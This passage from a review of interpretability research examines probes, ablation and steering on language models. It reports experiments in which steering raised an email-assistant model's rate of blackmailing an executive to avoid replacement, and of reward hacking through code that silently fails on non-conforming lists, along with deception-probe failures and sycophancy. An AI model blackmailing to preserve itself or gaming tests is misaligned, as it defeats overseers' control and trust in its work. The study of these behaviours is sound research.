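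For example, suppose that activations consist of two numbers, which vary independently within each group. The groups differ by 3 in the first number, which has a standard deviation of 3, and by 1 in the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula divides each difference by the variance, giving weights of 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and 1/0.01 = 100. The probe therefore relies almost entirely on the second number. This is appropriate for telling the groups apart, because they differ by ten standard deviations in that number. But if later layers respond mainly to the first number, adding a multiple of w will hardly affect those layers.

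Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four of their 41 conflicts. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2 per cent of usable replies. Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 15.6 per cent and caused refusals and repetition. They also trained a separate probe for each conflict. Steering with each of these four directions alone gave between 11 and 26 per cent, and steering with their average gave 39.5 per cent at the same strength and 53 per cent at a greater strength.

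Averaging might help by cancelling whatever is specific to one conflict, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a single probe trained on all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average and still steered worse. The improvement was also uneven, with two of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment staying near zero.

Bajwa and Poesio found that the best type of direction for reading and the best type for steering both vary by concept. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector, but adding the difference of means had the largest effect. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe detected best and a variant of logistic regression steered best. Steering mostly changed how the model judged a transcript and had little effect on its own replies.

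In the third study, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking used |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely feature i's direction dᵢ aligns with the weights w of an established truth probe. The second used the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature's activation would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

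They then removed sets of features from the activation just before the answer and counted how many answers changed.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
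| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe had a small effect on the answers, although it changed the probe's score more than removing those high in both rankings did. The effect on the answers was small partly because alignment ignores how active a feature is. Feature i contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the probe's score, where fᵢ is its activation, so a well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes almost nothing. Removing the set chosen with activity in mind affected the answers nearly three times as much.

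The last row of the table supports only a narrow reading of the paper's title. The probe's direction affected the answers, and the 16 features in the best set accounted for nearly as many changes as the whole direction. But the probe's weights and large gradients were equally poor guides to which features mattered, so finding those features required an intervention.

It is also unclear whether the direction controls anything like truthfulness. In one run, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before the researchers removed any features. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 of these answers to "False" and only four "False" answers to "True", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features may only make the word "True" more likely.

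An intervention can change a probe's reading without improving the system's behaviour, so behaviour has to be measured separately. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce speech recognition errors on recordings of men by moving the activations towards those for women, whose recordings produced fewer errors. In one system, the share of male speakers whom a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8 to 99.87 per cent, but the error rate rose slightly, from 36.8 to 36.9 per cent.

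### Prediction without causation

A probe can help monitor a model for deception if the feature it reads correlates with deception, even if that feature does not cause it, just as a smoke alarm is useful although smoke does not cause fires. Some probes detect deception well in scenarios unlike their training data. Jayabahu reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios in which a model deceives strategically.

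Further training can break the correlation a probe relies on. Jayabahu also cites a study in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning had not rewarded the models for evading the probes.

Most deception probes detect deception in text that the model has already written. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how likely a behaviour was to appear in the rest of a response. They used four reasoning models and six kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, complying with harmful requests and obeying instructions hidden in data. To get the labels, they cut a response after each sentence, had the model finish it at least ten times from that point, and recorded the share of completions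 that showed the behaviour. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request in 70 per cent of completions when the first sentence of its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", and in 40 per cent when it began with "Alright".

The probe had to predict this share from only the activation at the end of the sentence. On new prompts, it identified the more likely outcome in 64 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the behaviour. These accuracies can be misleading, because always guessing the same outcome also does well when a behaviour is very common or very rare. For example, gpt-oss-20b obeyed the hidden instructions in 85 per cent of its replies. But in all 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probes also estimated the probabilities more closely than a constant guess of the average did. For sycophancy, refusal and hidden instructions, their estimates were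 typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Probes trained only on finished answers predicted the outcome much worse, especially early in the reasoning. A feature that detects flattery in text already written is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will flatter.

The predictions were accurate enough to be used to change the model's behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues had the model write ten candidates for each sentence and kept the one that the probe (here a non-linear one) rated most or least likely to lead to the behaviour. For one model, this moved the rate of sycophancy from 70 per cent down to 14 or up to 94. This shows that the probe can identify which sentences lead towards sycophancy, but not that the model uses the feature, because the method didn't alter any activations.

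Their new prompts came from the same six datasets as the training prompts. Forecasts across different settings have been weaker. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes read a model's activations just before the model began to reason and predicted whether it would later produce a certain marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and its result was compatible with chance on two of them. One difference-of-means direction reached 0.931 on one benchmark and fell below chance on another.

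Forecasting a model's activations before probing them may improve predictions of its behaviour. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes a second network that predicts, from the prompt alone, the model's activations during its answer. Applying behaviour probes to these forecasts worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though some gains were small and the prompts were new examples of a familiar kind.

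### When a reading is evidence about a disposition

A probe for a disposition has to work on kinds of situation it wasn't trained on. For flattery, researchers could train a probe on replies to poems, business plans, political opinions and computer code, and test it on disputes about facts. They could then repeat this, leaving out each of the other kinds in turn.

In the conflicting-instructions study, a probe trained and tested on all kinds of conflict together had a balanced accuracy of 95 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on a single category of conflict, the average was 68 per cent on that same category and 50 per cent, or chance, on other categories. On gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 65 per cent within a category and 56 per cent across categories. The probe that reached 95 per cent had probably combined separate cues for separate kinds of conflict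 rather than detecting a general readiness to side with the system prompt.

The reading must also come before the behaviour and concern more than a single reply. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes probes that predict properties of the current run from forecasts about the distribution of future runs, such as whether the model would give the same answer again. Each of Kortukov and colleagues' labels is a probability estimated from repeated completions, which comes closer to a disposition than a single outcome does. But their later readings depend on the reasoning already written, so they describe the model together with that text. A more direct test of the trained model's own tendency would be to take a reading at the end of the prompt and compare it with the share of many sampled replies that are flattering.

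A probe could meet both requirements by detecting that the user hopes for praise. Such a probe might predict flattery of poets, programmers and people with business plans before the model writes anything, whether or not the flattery depends on the representation the probe reads.

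## Ablation: what removing a feature shows

Premise 2 of the argument is that removing the feature makes the behaviour less likely. Researchers test this by ablating (removing) the feature, running the rest of the network as usual, and measuring how the behaviour changes.

Removing something from a network means putting another value in its place, because later layers still need a number to compute with. If a is the output of a neuron or an attention head on the current prompt, the usual replacements are:

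- *Zero ablation:* the number 0.
- *Mean ablation:* the average of a over a reference set of prompts.
- *Resampling ablation:* the value that a takes on some other prompt.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a further option, a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

*Directional ablation* removes a feature's direction from an activation h. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, the new activation is

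h′ = h − (h · v)v

In the invented network with two-number activations, the politeness direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The polite request (1, 7) has strength 6.2 along it, so ablation subtracts 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.72, 4.96). Four of the six requests change as follows:

| Request | Activation | Strength | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| polite | (1, 7) | 6.2 | (−2.72, 2.04) |
| rude | (−2, 3) | 1.2 | (−2.72, 2.04) |
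| polite | (7, 3) | 6.6 | (3.04, −2.28) |
| rude | (4, −1) | 1.6 | (3.04, −2.28) |

Each polite request now has the same activation as a rude one, so any later layer would process the two identically. The differences at right angles to v remain, so the first two requests are still far from the last two. Real activations would not match up this neatly, and other directions might also carry some information about politeness.

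### Why the replacement value matters

Directional ablation sets the strength along v to zero, which is not a neutral value in this example. The six requests have strengths between 1.2 and 6.6, so a strength of zero is further towards the rude end than any real request. If the model became curt after the ablation, the reason might be that every request now looked extremely rude. Adding back the average strength avoids this:

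h′ = h − (h · v)v + 3.9v

This version moves the average polite request and the average rude one to the same point, (2.5, 3), halfway between them.

The same problem affects whole components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive, and some of those later components may matter for the task. Mean ablation is less likely to do this, although a mean can be unnatural too. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all prompts and at 8 on the other half, its mean of 4 never occurs. Resampling inserts the value that the component takes on another prompt, so the value is always one that really occurs, but it also brings in information about that prompt.

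The choice can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Zeroing these neurons cut the margin (the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one) by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The effect also appeared when Yavuz rephrased the questions or asked new ones. By the usual standards, the model's knowledge of capitals seemed to depend on these neurons.

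Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, and the margin stayed the same. The values had barely differed between questions. A typical neuron's value was about 2.5 and varied by about 0.1. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that later layers depended on. Zeroing removed that signal, but nothing suggests that it removed information about Paris or Stockholm. The comparison with random neurons could not have shown this, because most random neurons don't supply such a signal.

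Other neurons passed the stricter test. Yavuz also used questions that need two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For neurons selected on these questions in a larger Qwen model, substituting values from an unrelated question did about as much harm as setting them to zero, so their contribution does vary with the question.

### When a behaviour disappears because of general damage

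Ablating a feature can damage an ability that many behaviours depend on, including the one being studied, even when the replacement value is a natural one. Suppose that an ablation reduces the share of a model's replies that contain flattery from 20 to 5 per cent, but also reduces the share that are coherent from 95 to 30 per cent. If only coherent replies can contain flattery, the rate of flattery among them has fallen from just 21 to 17 per cent, so most of the overall drop comes from the loss of coherence.

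Removing an equal number of random components from the same layers is a useful control for whether any removal of that size would have had the effect. It does not show that the chosen components are specific to flattery, because removing components that the model needs for grammar would also do far more harm than removing random ones. Researchers therefore also need to test unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or answering factual questions, with the chosen components removed.

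### When a behaviour survives the ablation

A component may play a part in a behaviour even if the behaviour continues without it, because other components may have compensated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

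Researchers can measure this *self-repair* by comparing two numbers. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right token. If nothing else changed, removing the component would lower the logit by exactly that amount, so

self-repair = actual change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If a head directly adds 3 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this for individual attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. They found self-repair in models of many sizes and several families, but it was usually incomplete.

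Garg and Beck (2026) summarise this work in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* and list two mechanisms that partly explain self-repair. Neither requires a spare component that detects the damage. The first is the rescaling step that transformers apply to the residual stream. If a removed component had made the vector longer, the rescaling now enlarges everything else in it, including other contributions to the right answer. The second involves neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components have written, and that cancel less when part of that input is missing. McGrath and colleagues had already found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token.

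Garg and Beck studied recovery from damaged inputs. They trained a small ten-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. The model often gave the right continuation anyway, although it had seen only intact sequences in training. To find out what the recovery depended on, they ablated four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer at a time. Accuracy, averaged over the layers they tried, changed little. Recovery does not generally seem to depend on any single layer's heads, though the average could hide one layer that matters a lot.

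Because of self-repair, removing several candidates together is a better test than removing one, since it leaves fewer parts of the network to compensate.

Even a successful ablation does not show that the removed part is the only one that matters. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal of harmful requests in a range of chat models depended largely on one direction. A year later, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that could each control refusal, which suggests that the original direction is only part of the basis of refusal.

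Yavuz found something similar with neurons. For each two-step question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had on a question about only the first step. In three small models, this made the first-step answer more likely than the right one (for example, "France" rather than "Paris") for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Replacing 12 random neurons never did this. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer, so a researcher who found only one of them could have reported it as *the* neurons responsible.

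### Tracing the route of an edited value

Ablation can also show how information moves through a network. In the state-tracking experiment, Shih and colleagues edited the hidden bit stored at one token, and the model computed the next state from the edited value. To find the route this value takes, they repeated the edit while ablating 38 candidate parts of the network one at a time. Many of these were attention edges, the links through which one layer's attention reads a particular token while processing another.

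They scored each run by how much more often the model's next hidden bit fitted the edited state than the original one:

S = P(next bit fits the edited state) − P(next bit fits the original state)

In the quaternion task, S was 0.595 with the network intact. Blocking a single edge in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit, reduced S by 94 per cent, to 0.035. No other candidate reduced it by more than 15 per cent. Restoring what the edge carries brought S back to 0.595, and blocking a similar edge from the visible bits left it at about 0.59. A second sample of cases gave the same result.

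The square task had no such bottleneck. Blocking the same edge in layer 22 again had the largest effect, but it removed only 24 per cent of S. Shih and colleagues therefore chose a fixed set of four edges and tested it on eight more samples. Blocking all four removed an average of 68.7 per cent of S across all ten samples. On the eight new samples, it lowered S by 0.532, compared with a median of 0.055 for random sets of four edges.

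| Edge | Fall in S when blocked alone | Loss of effect when left out of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four together | 0.532 | |

The layer 23 edge looks like the least important of the four when each is blocked alone, but blocking only the other three has about half the effect of blocking all four. One explanation is that this edge can carry the value when the others are blocked, which would be a small case of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues described.

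The two tasks differ much less in how they store the value. The edit reached its full effect with one direction in the quaternion task and two in the square task, out of 3,584 dimensions. A value can therefore be stored in very few directions and still affect the output through many components, so finding a compact feature doesn't show that only a few components use it.

Another test checked for general damage by running the unedited model with the layer 22 edge blocked. The model still predicted the right hidden bit in 82 per cent of the quaternion cases, where guessing would give 50. This is good evidence that blocking the edge did not simply break the model. It also means that the model can usually get the right answer without that edge, perhaps by using earlier states and moves in the text. The edge is nearly indispensable for the edit's effect but matters much less for the model's ordinary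 performance.

### Hallucination neurons

The state-tracking task involves only one behaviour, which follows a known rule. To show that a feature is part of the basis of a broad disposition, researchers would need to remove a small part of the network and see related changes in behaviour across many kinds of situation. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims such a result for *hallucination*, a model's stating of plausible falsehoods.

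They asked six language models trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the total output of its MLP layer, then trained a linear probe to recognise wrong answers from these contributions. The training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights *H-Neurons*. Depending on the model, these made up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

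On new trivia answers, half of them wrong, probes using H-Neurons correctly classified 70 to 84 per cent as right or wrong, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for probes using equally many random neurons. The H-Neuron probes also worked on biomedical questions.

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0, which is zero ablation, and 3. They measured four behaviours:

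- accepting a false premise, as in a question about the feathers of cats
- adopting false information from the prompt
- giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it
- complying with a harmful request

All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose and less common as it fell, though not in every model. In the smallest model, the tendency to give up correct answers rose and then declined. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one case of it.

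If that is right, a tiny part of the network affects a broad disposition. But Gao and colleagues describe no random-neuron control for these four tests, although they used one for detection. They chose the number of neurons partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with those neurons suppressed, which should have excluded sets whose removal does severe damage. Milder damage could still explain some of the results. Running the neurons at triple strength might disrupt the model enough that it changes right answers to wrong ones when challenged, which would be scored as more compliance. Zeroing them might weaken the model so that it makes less use of information in the prompt, which would be scored as less compliance.

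Two replies tested the neurons' effect on factual accuracy, with random controls. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) selected neurons separately for six domains, including law, finance and computer code. In three models, zeroing the neurons' activations changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and tripling them had no larger effect. The neurons also detected hallucinations much better in the domain they were selected for (average AUROC 0.783) than in the others (0.563). Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons mark hallucination but do not control it.

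Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that suppressing nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. If the neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with the choice of neurons. The researchers regard the result as confirming that the neurons have a causal role, but they did not test other abilities and say that they cannot rule out general damage.

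They also found that the probe's selection of neurons was partly arbitrary. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of probe tends to keep one and give the others a weight of zero. That may help explain why ablation had weak effects, because the remaining neurons could supply much of the information the removed ones carried.

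Narrower claims about such neurons may hold up better. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) selects neurons separately for each field of a bibliographic entry and reports that suppressing them improves accuracy on that field. Removing the same number of random neurons instead harmed performance indiscriminately. We would expect this pattern if a behaviour depends on particular neurons, but each result covers only one kind of error.

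Neither reply repeated the four tests of compliance, so Gao and colleagues' broadest claim still lacks an independent check. A convincing check would run the same four tests with random neurons scaled by the same factors, and also measure some abilities unrelated to compliance.

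## Steering: what adding a feature shows

When Gao and colleagues tripled the activations of their H-Neurons, they were testing something close to premise 3 of the argument, that changing the feature is enough to change the behaviour. The usual test of this premise is steering. If h is an activation, v is a vector of length one in the feature's direction and α is the strength, the steered activation is

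h′ = h + αv

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) explains that the forward pass then continues from h′ instead of h. The weights stay the same, so any change in the output comes from how the rest of the network processes the added vector.

Activations differ in size between models and layers, so α = 5 could be enormous in one place and negligible in another. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore state the strength as a fraction s of the average length of the residual stream at the layer in question:

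h′ = h + s · (average ‖h‖) · v

In the invented network with two-number activations, the activations for the six requests have an average length of about 5. Moving the average rude request onto the average polite one also takes a vector of length 5, so the strength needed is about 1. In a real network, a much smaller strength can have a large effect, because thousands of features share the activation and each accounts for little of its length. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a vector's projection onto a randomly chosen direction is typically about a hundredth of the vector's length. A strength of 0.05 would add a vector about five times as long as that projection.

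Researchers can also multiply the feature's existing strength by a factor k instead of adding a fixed amount:

h′ = h + (k − 1)(h · v)v

Multiplying a feature's strength by k leaves it unchanged when k = 1, removes it when k = 0 (directional ablation), and triples it when k = 3. Unlike adding a fixed vector, which introduces the feature everywhere, multiplying has no effect where the feature is absent.

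### Layer, tokens, strength and controls

Researchers who steer a model must choose one or more layers, a set of tokens and a strength. The choice of tokens affects what the experiment tests, because steering the user's message changes how the model processes what it reads, while steering the reply changes the model's state as it writes. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steers only the tokens that the model generates, at a fixed strength of α = 5. In an August 2025 example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers steered a Claude Haiku model at every position of the prompt with a feature related to preschool children. When asked its age, the model normally explained that it was an AI, but with steering it answered that it was five years old.

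When adding a feature changes a model's answer, the change alone is weak evidence that the feature's content caused it, because any sufficiently large disturbance changes answers. The first control is to add random directions of the same length. In one of Shih and colleagues' tests of function vectors, a random direction also had some effect, so only the function vector's effect beyond that could be due to its content.

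Researchers should also try steering at a range of strengths in both directions. If the feature controls the behaviour, we would expect adding a little of it to have a small effect and subtracting it to have the opposite effect. An effect that appears only at the highest strength may be a sign that steering has disrupted the network's processing.

Researchers also need to check that the steered text remains coherent and still answers the question. A judge that scores only flattery may give a high score to a string of compliments that doesn't address what the user asked.

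### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from stories are a good test of premise 3, because the researchers had already measured when the vectors are active without intervention. They first studied preferences by describing 64 activities to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in pairs and asking which it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They took the letter with the higher logit, A or B, as the model's choice. From these choices they calculated an Elo score, as used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

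Before any steering, an activity's score correlated with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and the "hostile" vector (−0.74). The vectors might only have reflected how pleasant an activity sounds, without affecting the choice.

The researchers then divided the activities into two equal groups. In one group, they added an emotion vector to the tokens describing each activity, at strength 0.5 across several middle layers. They left the other group alone and asked for all the choices again. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a lead of D points over its rival should win with probability

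1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If two activities were evenly matched before steering, the steered one would win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's correlation with preference in the unsteered model (a correlation of 0.85). This is a strong control because all the vectors were added at the same strength. If steering had worked by disrupting the model, there would be no reason for its effects to match correlations measured beforehand.

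A strength of 0.5 is still very large, at half the length of an average activation. Steering the description might also change how the model interprets the activity. If steering adds bliss to the description of a data-formatting job, the model may no longer process the job as routine work, and the higher score would then be for a different activity.

The scores also measure only the model's stated preferences. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models at the same strength as they answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine ways of extracting a steering vector and found that the directions affecting a model's reports about its risk-taking were largely separate from those affecting its behaviour. The Elo results therefore don't show that Claude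 would work harder or more willingly on an activity after steering.

### Blackmail and reward hacking

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for evidence about actions in the test where the model plays Alex, the email assistant. In the version they report in detail, Alex learns from company emails that a new AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. They used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version shows so much awareness of being tested that it never commits blackmail in this scenario.

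The researchers first ran six variants of the prompt 50 times each without steering. Variants that led to more blackmail tended to have higher values of the "desperate" vector and lower values of the "calm" vector, even on tokens before the model's response. They then steered throughout the test at strengths from −0.1 to +0.1.

They ran a similar experiment on *reward hacking*, which here means passing a programming test in a way that defeats its purpose. In seven tasks, the model had to write code to satisfy tests that no legitimate solution could pass. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by using a formula that works only for such lists. The table gives the rates for the replacement scenario and the list-adding task.

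| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, raising the steering strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of reward hacking from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. Raising "calm" over the same range reduced the rate from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. The pattern was fairly consistent from task to task.

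These effects are large for a modest steering strength, and they reverse when the vector's sign is reversed. The two vectors are probably not independent evidence, though. The researchers estimated which words each vector makes more or less likely, and "desperate" was among the words that the "calm" vector suppresses most. Adding the "calm" vector may therefore partly amount to subtracting desperation.

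In their main account of the blackmail test, the researchers compare emotion vectors with one another rather than with random directions. This comparison partly serves as a control, because the vectors had quite different effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance increases it. The result for "sad" also shows that the effect of "desperate" isn't simply due to it being a negative emotion. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and in those runs the model expressed few of the moral reservations it usually expressed even when it blackmailed Kyle.

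Anger had a less regular effect. The blackmail rate peaked when the researchers added "angry" at a strength of about 0.025 and fell at higher strengths. At 0.1 the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. These runs would look like an improvement if researchers measured only the blackmail rate.

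Steering with "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail in a situation that already supplied a threat, a deadline and a compromising secret. It could hardly have that effect in a conversation about recipes. Premise 3 is therefore always relative to a family of situations. The shift of 50 percentage points was measured in one scenario, on one snapshot of the model, and does not measure how often the released model would blackmail anyone, with or without steering.

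### Behaviour without emotional language

Steering with the "desperate" vector might affect behaviour through the text the model writes. The vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so the model would write a few frantic words and then continue from them as a frantic character would. Some of the blackmail transcripts fit this explanation, because the reasoning becomes visibly more agitated before the model decides to threaten Kyle.

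In one transcript from the list task, with "desperate" added at +0.05, the model tried Python's built-in function, saw the test fail and examined the test data. It then wrote a function that checks up to ten numbers for even spacing before applying a formula that works only for evenly spaced lists. The function would give a wrong total, without any warning, for a list that broke the pattern later on. The researchers saw no clear sign of desperation or other emotion in the transcript. By contrast, when they subtracted "calm", the model wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

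Steering can thus change what a model does without adding any sign of emotion to its writing, and a person who monitored only the tone of the transcript would have missed the change. The result is stronger evidence that the vector affects behaviour than that it represents an emotion, because a representation of urgency, or of pressure to finish a task, could have the same effect on a programmer's choices and would also be active in stories about desperate people.

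### Sycophancy and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in conversations where users made implausible claims or objected to its earlier answers. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the replies more sycophantic. Subtracting them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

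In one conversation, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained how coincidence and selective memory could account for this, and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" at +0.1, it described the user's ability as a gift and recommended painting hopeful scenes. With "loving" at −0.1, it gave much the same sceptical arguments as the unsteered model, but more bluntly. With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user, said they were having a breakdown and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

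A good reply to this user is both kind and accurate, and moving along any one of these directions tended to improve one quality and worsen the other. This suggests that the "loving" vector is not a sycophancy feature in the sense the argument depends on. In the unsteered model, it was most active on the supportive parts of replies and less active where the model disagreed with the user. It may represent warmth, which becomes sycophancy when it is strong enough to remove the disagreement.

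### Brief and sustained activation

Steering in the blackmail experiment keeps the feature active for longer than in an ordinary run. In the unsteered transcript of the Alex test, the "desperate" vector was strongly active only at certain points, such as the executive's plea for secrecy. Steering adds the same amount of the vector at every point, including during a news item about a new executive and an email praising Alex's work.

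The second column of this table lists invented values for a feature's natural strengths. The other columns show what different interventions would do to them.

| Part of the text | Natural | 3 added | 3 subtracted | Doubled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plea for secrecy | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Second routine email | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Approaching deadline | 5 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
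| Closing message | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Adding 3 preserves the differences between the parts but removes the intervals in which the feature was inactive. The effects can also accumulate, because each steered token stores altered keys and values in the KV cache. When the model generates its decision about Kyle, it can attend to hundreds of earlier tokens that all carry some added desperation. In an ordinary run, only a few of those tokens would carry desperation.

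Steering at every token therefore sustains an activation that is normally brief. This creates something like the lasting mood that Sofroniew and colleagues looked for in the unsteered model and did not find. The 72 per cent figure measures the effect of sustained activation of the "desperate" vector in that scenario, not how much its natural, intermittent activation contributes to the 22 per cent of unsteered runs that end in blackmail.

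When "desperate" was subtracted, the blackmail rate fell from 22 per cent to zero, but this may not settle that question, because subtraction does more than cancel the natural activation. In the invented example, it also pushes the feature to −3 during routine emails, where there was no desperation to remove. The model may have refrained from blackmail because it was unusually undesperate throughout, rather than because it lacked the usual peaks.

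Doubling or removing the feature would preserve its natural timing better. Researchers could also subtract the vector only around the plea and the deadline, and compare this with subtracting it from the same number of tokens in routine emails. If the natural peaks matter, subtracting it around the plea and the deadline should reduce blackmail much more.

The preference experiment is closer to natural conditions in this respect, because the researchers steered only the words describing an activity. But they steered ten times as strongly, which is less natural.

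Sustained activation can also occur without steering. In an unsteered run of the list task, activation of the "desperate" vector began low, rose as the first attempts failed, and stayed high during the third attempt, while the model considered the shortcut. It fell when the tests passed. A long agentic task with repeated failures might keep the vector active for thousands of tokens, and the steering results could be quite a good guide to such a task.

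### Which behaviours respond to steering

The method that found effective directions in Claude may not find one for every behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. These included writing habits such as double spacing, recognisable types such as pirates, personality traits, undesirable behaviours such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each one, they computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 from 100 examples of the behaviour and 100 of its absence or opposite. A second language model then scored the steered replies from 0 to 100 for strength of the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

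As the researchers increased the steering strength, the score for the behaviour generally rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. A study that used one fixed strength for every behaviour could therefore miss the peak for some and record mostly degraded output for others.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model to adopt the behaviour. These are the average scores for four of their five categories:

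| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Recognisable types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

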